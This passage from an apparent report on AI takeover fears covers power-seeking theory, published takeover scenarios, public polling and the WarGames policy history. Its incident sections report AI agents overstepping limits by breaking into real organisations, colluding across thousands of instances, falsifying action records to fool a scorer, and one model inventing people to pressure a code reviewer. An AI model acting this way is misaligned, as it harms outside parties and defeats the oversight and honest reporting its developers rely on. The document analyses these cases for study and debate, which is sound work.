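In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result by counting rearrangements of values, which don't have to be random. For example, the fixed values 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 is behind door A in 6 of these and behind door B in 18. For every arrangement that favours A, swapping A's value with one behind B produces an arrangement that favours B. This is what they mean by saying that "most" goals favour the side with more options.

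They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over all possible goals, the best result the agent could reach from its current position. If the values in the door example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 behind door A and 0.75 behind door B, so choosing B counts as seeking power. In this sense, a person with savings has more power than a person in prison, whatever either wants to do.

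Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. If the player turns left, a ghost kills him and the game stops in a single final state. The other directions leave thousands of possible final states. Avoiding the ghost is therefore better under most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to the real score.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The three-in-four result depends on the values being random. If designers gave obeying a shutdown the highest value, the best outcome would always be behind door A. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power.

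The agent also has to be patient. Suppose a corridor leads to three rooms, and a shortcut leads more quickly to just two of them. If the agent even slightly prefers to arrive sooner, the corridor is the better choice only when the room the shortcut doesn't reach is the best, which happens one time in three. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a case in which the action that keeps more options open is likewise the wrong choice two times in three.

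A bigger difficulty is that the theorem is about optimal policies, meaning rules for action that no other rule could beat, in a simplified world that the agent can observe completely. Companies, however, train AI models by making behaviour that scored well more likely, and the finished model may repeat habits that worked in training without comparing all the possible outcomes.

Turner himself has come to object to people using his theorem as evidence that trained models will seek power. Before that, in a 2022 essay, "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", he argued that reward shapes a network's behaviour but need not become its goal. With Prasad Tadepalli, he also extended the theorem to some agents that don't choose optimally, provided that small changes can redirect them towards many different goals. The mathematics can't settle whether current models meet this condition, because that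 depends on how training works.

The theorem shows that a machine could seek power without malice or human instincts, but it gives no probability that a particular model will do so. Turner and colleagues also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when such an agent would take power from others.

### Why an AI would need the power grid

For a power grid, instrumental convergence predicts nearly the opposite of the November rumour. An AI system runs on computers that need constant electricity. If its aims required it to keep running, a three-day worldwide blackout would be a disaster for it, and it would have a reason to keep the supply working until it had a substitute.

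Backup generators would solve the problem only briefly. A 100-megawatt data centre running on diesel would burn roughly 600,000 litres a day, or about 20 road tankers' worth, and the refineries and pumps that supply the tankers need electricity too. A site with its own gas plant could last longer, as long as someone kept the gas flowing. Chips and cooling pumps also wear out. People do most of the repairs, and the factories that make the spare parts depend on the grid. To do without human workers and the existing grid, an AI would need something like a second industrial economy, with its own mines, factories and robots.

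The argument has exceptions. An AI running in one region could cut the power in another, since the world's grids are separate. It could threaten a blackout without causing one, or cause one by mistake. An AI that would finish its task within the hour might not need electricity after that. People who use AI to attack a grid have their own motives, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

An AI that needed electricity would gain more from protecting its supply than from destroying it. It might, for example, try to stop operators from disconnecting its data centre. The version of the rumour in which people black out the world to stop an AI therefore makes more sense than the one in which the AI causes the blackout, though disconnecting the data centres would be a far less damaging way to stop it.

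### Electricity in the published scenarios

The best-known takeover scenarios by AI researchers mostly treat electricity as something the AI needs. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, places China's largest AI data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station. It has two endings, neither of which depends on a blackout. In the worse one, the AIs cooperate with people for years while robots build a new economy. Once the robots can do the work, the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other ending, the developers slow down and keep control.

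Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes from its developer but still depends on people to keep its computers running. It spreads a disease that causes cancer, and people give it more computers in the hope of a cure. Sable stops needing people only when it has machines of its own. The book also describes how an AI might endanger people by generating too much electricity, building power plants until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

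Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) comes closer to the popular picture of collapse. In one part, people gradually lose influence to automated systems that pursue easily measured targets, such as profits or reported crime. In another, a war or natural disaster causes some automated systems to fail, and the failures spread to others, like a cascade on a power grid, until people can't regain control. Electricity could fail in this scenario without any AI deciding to switch it off.

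All these scenarios are stories too. Added detail makes them easier to imagine, but a chain of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening in full. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Sable's story illustrates one of many possible routes. They compare it to playing a much stronger chess opponent, where you can expect to lose but cannot predict the moves. This is a fair defence of the method, but it assumes that the AI is the stronger player, which critics dispute. The scenarios are good evidence of what these researchers expect. Their agreement about electricity adds little to the argument from instrumental convergence, because most of the scenarios started from that argument.

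### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages that the agents had sent each other.

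OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises and intended each agent to work alone. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models. These unsolved exercises made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed.

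The agents were trying to pass their test. Many already had the secret code that counted as the answer, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the second motive. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

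The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or services. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do.

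Some of this behaviour looks like instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. But they showed little sign of protecting themselves. Some ran experiments likely to crash their own run or make them fail, so that others could learn from the result, and other agents pressed them to do it. A few of the agents that ran these experiments thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

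The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and they joined in anyway. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the automatic scorer and didn't mention fooling people. They caution that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material and could have missed better-hidden falsifications. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, and they agreed with the company on seven questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

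OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning.

### The tests at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model accessed several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, harmful software ran on 15 real computers. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

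The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it found that its target was real.

In July, Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and considered its cyber incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a later Anthropic assessment contradicts this explanation and adds a fourth incident. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. Anthropic gave the first explanation, the more comfortable one for the company, within a week of finding the incidents.

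Britain's AISI discovered a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

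AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs wrongly suggested that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

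AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood the situation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers edited the model's notes to say clearly that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When they asked it whether the attack would cause harm, it agreed that it would and then went ahead.

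Anthropic replayed the case from a chosen point in the original run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent is the rate of attack once the model had reached that point, not the rate across all tests. In AISI's original tests, about 8 per cent of the runs contained an unsanctioned action of any kind. The difference between models is more useful because it suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour.

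### From unauthorised action to takeover

These incidents show that AI agents can attack real organisations without any human asking them to, and that large numbers of them can do so. A year earlier, the main evidence for such behaviour came from invented scenarios such as the shutdown and blackmail tests.

These incidents don't show an attempt to take over. None of the investigators describes an agent seeking lasting control over people or reaching a power company's control equipment, though Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into. A takeover would also have to succeed after people had noticed it and tried to stop it, whereas AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of its alarm and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

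Noticing the activity was harder. OpenAI's agents had left each other messages since May, and one team saw some of this, but the people who responded to a security incident in early July didn't understand its significance. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as beginning when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. OpenAI lost control for a while by that definition, but not by one that requires that people can no longer shut the system down.

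In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The review covers only the risks of AI automating research and development, so it can't rule out other dangers. Its findings also may not hold for long, because companies will keep releasing more capable models.

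### What the critics say

Many critics think researchers attribute human instincts to machines. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that a machine would have no such desire unless someone built it in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already answered this argument with the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. LeCun replied that designers could add safeguards and correct a robot that behaved this way.

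The Hugging Face breach supports Russell's point that an agent can collect passwords and access without any built-in wish to dominate. It also supports LeCun's answer to some extent, because OpenAI stopped the agents and changed its safeguards. But that answer depends on people noticing the problem while they can still correct it, and OpenAI took until 19 July to notice an attack that began on 11 July.

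The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts part of the formal argument but thinks it proves much less than Bostrom claimed. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), he studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they lean towards keeping their desires and having more choices later, but found no general tendency towards self-preservation or gathering resources. He concluded that this gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

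Researchers who worry about power-seeking can reasonably reply that nobody trains AI models by choosing goals at random. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their test environment during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. Training then reinforced this behaviour. A model can therefore learn to seek access because doing so led to higher scores, whether or not most possible goals would favour it. This evidence also fits Turner's later view that training creates habits, and it makes the worry more concrete but narrower, since a habit of looking for loopholes in tests may never develop into a plan for gaining power over people.

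Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticise the assumption that capable AI systems will gain power. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that people decide what AI systems may control, and that companies can limit, monitor and test those systems as they do other dangerous technology. Their case is persuasive for a substation, where engineers have to connect an agent before it can operate anything. It is less reassuring for ordinary computer networks, since OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but failed.

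The research claims in the table come from several different arguments, and few researchers would accept all of them.

| | Popular stories | Research claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | The AI hates people, fears being switched off or simply "wakes up" | Access, resources and continued operation help with many goals; in the breach of Hugging Face, the agents were trying to pass a test |
| **Means** | One network or switch gives the AI control of everything | Hacking, deception, biological weapons, or people gradually handing over decisions |
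| **Speed** | Hours or days, often on a date known in advance | Anything from a sudden collapse to decades of gradual change |
| **Role of the grid** | The AI cuts the power, or people cut it to stop the AI | The AI needs the power until it has a substitute; a blackout could still be a threat, a mistake or a side effect |
| **Evidence** | Retold laboratory tests, unrelated outages and anonymous posts | A theorem about ideal agents, laboratory tests and real break-ins by AI agents, but no attempted takeover |

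## What the public believes and what changes its mind

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and between a quarter and a third think extinction from AI is likely or a high risk. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people expect AI to cut off their electricity. A headline about "fear of AI" could refer to any of these worries. The latest of these surveys dates from October 2026, before the November outages and blackout rumours.

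### Concern about AI in general

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The concerned share was 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It reached 52 per cent by the summer of 2023 and has since stayed within two points of that level. It did not visibly change after the shutdown and blackmail tests of 2025 made headlines. The breach of Hugging Face came a few weeks after Pew's latest interviews, so these figures don't reflect it.

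Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The median across all 25 countries was 34 per cent.

Americans also expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April, and 46 per cent expected AI to have negative effects on society, while 28 per cent expected negative effects on their own lives. Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook found in 1984 that news reports change people's view of how dangerous the world is more than their view of their own danger. The survey result is consistent with that finding, but it may also be that people like the AI tools they use.

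Concern about AI is also milder than concern about many other things. In a March 2026 poll of 1,001 voters by Fox News (2026), 66 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86 per cent about inflation and 81 per cent about health care. Gallup found in 2025 that 31 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, down from 40 per cent in 2023. Most said it did equal amounts of harm and good.

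### Belief in extinction

Two polls taken within weeks of each other show how much a question's wording affects the answers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September, found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans in October to rate several risks from the growth of AI, only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

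The results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent may not call the risk high but may still be very concerned, since 2 per cent of the world's population is about 160 million people. The phrase "could potentially threaten" also covers outcomes short of extinction. Most of the gap disappears if we count only the 38 per cent who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Some of the rest may arise because Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone and Ipsos uses an online panel.

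Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only about one in fourteen of them named AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some may think the danger is distant or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have given the pollster an answer they wouldn't act on.

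When people compare AI with other dangers, they rank several above it. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens which causes were "the most likely to cause human extinction", allowing up to three answers. Sixteen per cent chose robots or AI, fewer than chose nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) or an asteroid (22). The question measures rank, not probability, so the 16 per cent would not include someone who thinks AI is dangerous but considers it only the fourth most likely cause.

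People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults in October 2025. Android Central (2025) reported that most thought AI would destroy humanity one day, while 61 per cent thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". At least one in ten respondents must have agreed with both. Both views could be true, because people could use a less intelligent AI to cause a catastrophe.

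When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. The majority view is closer to the record of attacks on power grids than to the films.

Some survey questions suggest the fears they are meant to measure. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether people could soon use AI dangerously, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or for "blackmailing users". According to its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 per cent answered yes. The result doesn't show how many had thought of blackmail before the question mentioned it, or which of the dangers they were agreeing with. Answers also depend on how the AI is described. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports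 the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, found that people were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general.

### Fear for the power supply

None of these surveys covers whether AI, or someone using it, will sabotage the power grid, and there seems to be no good survey that does. The closest question is in the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Those respondents could have been thinking of a bank or a hospital rather than a substation.

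Other polls concern AI's demand for electricity. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent lost jobs. Draeger discusses these answers together with data centres, so people who chose blackouts were probably thinking of a shortage, not an attack. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72 per cent of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason (Texas Scorecard, 2026).

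Many people also distrust the grid for reasons that may be unrelated to AI. The Center Square's *More than a third of American voters don't trust U.S. power grid* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of 2,659 registered voters surveyed in March said they did not trust it.

A better survey would ask everyone how likely a power cut of more than a day is where they live, but randomly vary the cause given in the question. The cause could be a storm, hackers using AI, an AI acting without instructions, or a shortage caused by data centres. Comparing the answers would show how much fear AI adds and which kind of story the added fear comes from.

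### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The critics point to harms that have already happened, such as biased decisions about people, disinformation and fake pornographic images. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from these harms, and some add that this suits technology companies.

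*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper objects that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, that wouldn't show that the investment reduced attention to present harms.

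A different version is about ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

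Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about either its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

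The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that experiment between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

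In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction didn't reverse that order.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers care less about present harms, but they don't settle the whole dispute. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiments didn't test the effect of years of exposure. The main result also relies on separate ratings, and a person can raise one rating without lowering another. Front-page space and legislators' time are limited, so more for one issue can mean less for another. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading anything about AI.

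The critics are often more worried about institutions than about readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The paper concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes was also cautious, saying in a statement published by the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

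Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that stories of human extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and say their own message tests support this. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and so have a professional interest in the results.

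### An evening at Harvard

A talk can change minds more than a headline, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event.

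They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

The difference comes from the answer format. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the next possible value after 50 per cent was 70. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, so a few people moving up one range can raise it by 20 points. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

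These 89 people were about half of the audience, and they had chosen to attend a talk on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, their median was already 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The researchers were not asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Nobody knows how people who would never attend such a talk would have reacted to it.

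The study also had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the argument didn't convince them, the average change among those who stayed overstates the talk's effect. To measure this effect, the organisers could have invited a random half of the applicants in March and the other half in April, and surveyed both halves before and after the March event. A survey some months later would have shown whether the change lasted.

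Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before the talk, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This difference deserves a better test, because the groups are small and people described their earlier knowledge only after the talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They were also measuring the effect of an event at which one of them spoke and the other moderated.

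### Fiction, vivid detail and conspiracy belief

Research on attitudes to AI has mostly relied on ordinary surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that only about one in eight used a survey experiment. Very few covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI in most takeover stories, which matches or exceeds human abilities. The best experiments on fiction and vivid detail are about robots or subjects other than AI.

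In 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave people a story whose characters made false statements about the real world. Readers became more likely to believe the statements, and the effect was stronger two weeks later than on the day they read the story. They may have remembered the claims but forgotten that they came from fiction. If so, people who half remember a film about a blackout could come to believe its false claims in the same way.

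Fiction can also calm people. In a 2015 study of 75 museum visitors by Martina Mara and Appel, those who read a science-fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found it less eerie than the others did. The study was small, but it is a reason not to assume that every story about machines makes people more afraid of them.

Adding detail to a description of an event can make it seem more probable, even though it makes the event less probable. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students how likely a flood was to drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America within a year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The earthquake version can't be more likely, because it is only one way for the flood to happen, but students gave it a higher probability. For the same reason, a story about an escaped AI that blacks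 out the world on a specific day can seem more likely than a vague warning of serious outages.

Something similar may happen in polls about extinction. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. In a separate YouGov survey, 41 per cent had the same concern about "a technology". AI is a technology, so the second figure ought to be at least as high as the first, though opinion may have changed between the surveys.

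To isolate the effect of vividness, researchers would need to present the same claim in a dramatic and a dry version. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes fairly close. Each AI expert read one of four passages, assigned at random, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future and a news article that did not mention existential risk. But the passages differed in author and argument, so a difference in the experts' reactions would not show that vividness caused it.

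In a 2024 study of 298 people, Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues found that those who tended to believe in conspiracies also tended to dislike AI. This doesn't establish that conspiracy belief causes the dislike. Someone who distrusts large companies may become suspicious of both their products and their motives, and some of that distrust is reasonable. The study measured attitudes to AI in general, so it doesn't show whether the same people believe claims that blackouts are staged.

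### Corrections and warnings

Fact-checks usually work on people who read them. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published tests of 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. On average the fact-checks lowered belief in a false claim by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. That may be long enough to counter a rumour that names a date, since someone who read a correction on 3 November could still have benefited on the 17th.

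Porter and Wood gave the corrections directly to their participants, whereas on social media many people see a correction late or never.

Another approach is to warn people before they meet the claim, which psychologists call prebunking or inoculation. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos explaining common tricks, such as frightening language and false choices, and showed some of them as advertisements on YouTube. They reported in 2022 that viewers were about 5 per cent better at recognising the tricks within a day of watching. The gain is small, but a video can reach millions of people cheaply. In experiments with more than 11,000 people, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that such effects fade as people forget the lesson and that a reminder can restore them.

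A warning about blackout rumours could explain that the next one will probably be linked to a real official notice, and that when the predicted date passes, a new one will replace it. People might then recognise the pattern when a new date, such as 3 December, appeared. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works.

### Arguing with a chatbot

The largest effects come from conversations. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three exchanges. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and about a quarter of the believers no longer thought the theory more likely true than false. The effect had not faded after two months. People in the control group talked to the model about something unrelated, and their beliefs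 hardly changed.

The chatbot could address the particular evidence a person had in mind, which a general fact-check can't do. For the November rumour, this might mean explaining the *Simpsons* episode to one person and the router in Arkansas to another. Follow-up experiments by the same researchers suggest that the facts caused most of the effect, which largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade without facts.

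Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 955 people and found that the conversations worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. This is encouraging for rumours about AI, but those would be a different test, because a person who believes that an AI has escaped and is deceiving everyone has a special reason to distrust an AI that denies it.

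The method can also spread false beliefs. In early 2026 Costello and a larger team reported experiments with 2,724 Americans in which GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory the participants were unsure about. The model strengthened belief about as effectively as it weakened it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. The effect of such conversations therefore depends heavily on the instructions a company or user gives the model.

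### Can a correction spare the real risk?

Correcting the false November rumour that an AI had escaped could also make readers stop believing the true report that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. No published experiment seems to have tested this effect with claims about AI, and the evidence from other subjects is mixed.

In a 2020 study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues corrected false statements that Donald Trump had made in his 2016 campaign. Even his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. By analogy, people could stop believing a story about a blackout and remain as concerned about AI as before. That would be good if their concern rests on other evidence, but less so if it came from the story they no longer believe.

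In a 2024 study, Hoes and colleagues ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test fact-checks, advice on recognising false news, and news coverage of misinformation. All three lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones.

Researchers can detect this problem only if they ask about both the false story and the true one. Suppose 40 per cent of a group believe in the escaped AI and 60 per cent believe the report about Hugging Face. If a correction lowers the first figure to 20 and leaves the second at 60, people have become better at telling the two apart. If both figures fall by 20 points, people have only become more doubtful. Researchers who asked only about the escaped AI would rate the correction as equally successful in either case.

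The experiment would need only two randomly assigned groups. One would read that no AI has escaped and that the November outages had ordinary causes. The other would read the same correction plus a sentence saying that AI agents did break into a real company in July, but that nobody has found one in a power company's controls. Both groups would then rate how much they believe the rumour and the true report, and how concerned they are about future AI. They would answer the same questions a month later. The added sentence might keep people believing the true report, or it might make the rumour seem more plausible.

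## What the stories do to trust and policy

Polls and experiments can show that a story changed people's beliefs, but its effect on government action is harder to show because officials rarely record that a film worried them. The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer can't distinguish the game from a real nuclear war and tries to win by launching the missiles.

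### From Camp David to a directive

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. One of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged the screening. The next Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like it could happen. A week later, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

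The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted in the magazine, says Reagan's question set off 15 months of memos, studies and meetings that ended with a directive on telecommunications and computer security on 17 September 1984. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives the same sequence in its summary of a talk by Kaplan.

An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), supports part of this account. On 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question, a working group met to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The new draft also covered computers, which a CIA official noted was a significant change in scope. This change is consistent with the film having had an influence, but neither the draft nor the official's note mentions the film. The National Security Agency (NSA),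 which prepared the draft, also had its own reason to include computers, because it would gain authority over their security.

People had raised the problem of computer security before *WarGames*. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the film's writers, had led a study of it for the Pentagon that appeared in 1970. A House subcommittee held a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982, according to the record in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984). In the summer of 1983, young hackers from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s made the news for breaking into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. According to the laboratory's summary, *Attacks on computers*, Congress held hearings on the 414s that year, and House members introduced six bills on computer crime. Members also watched clips from *WarGames*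 at hearings.

The film probably prompted the president's question about hackers in June 1983, and it may have made the directive earlier or broader, but experts already knew about the problem. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), lists foreign governments, terrorists and criminals as threats and doesn't mention a machine that starts a war by itself. A takeover story thus contributed to a policy on hacking, the part of the plot that Vessey's staff could confirm.

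### Biden and the submarine

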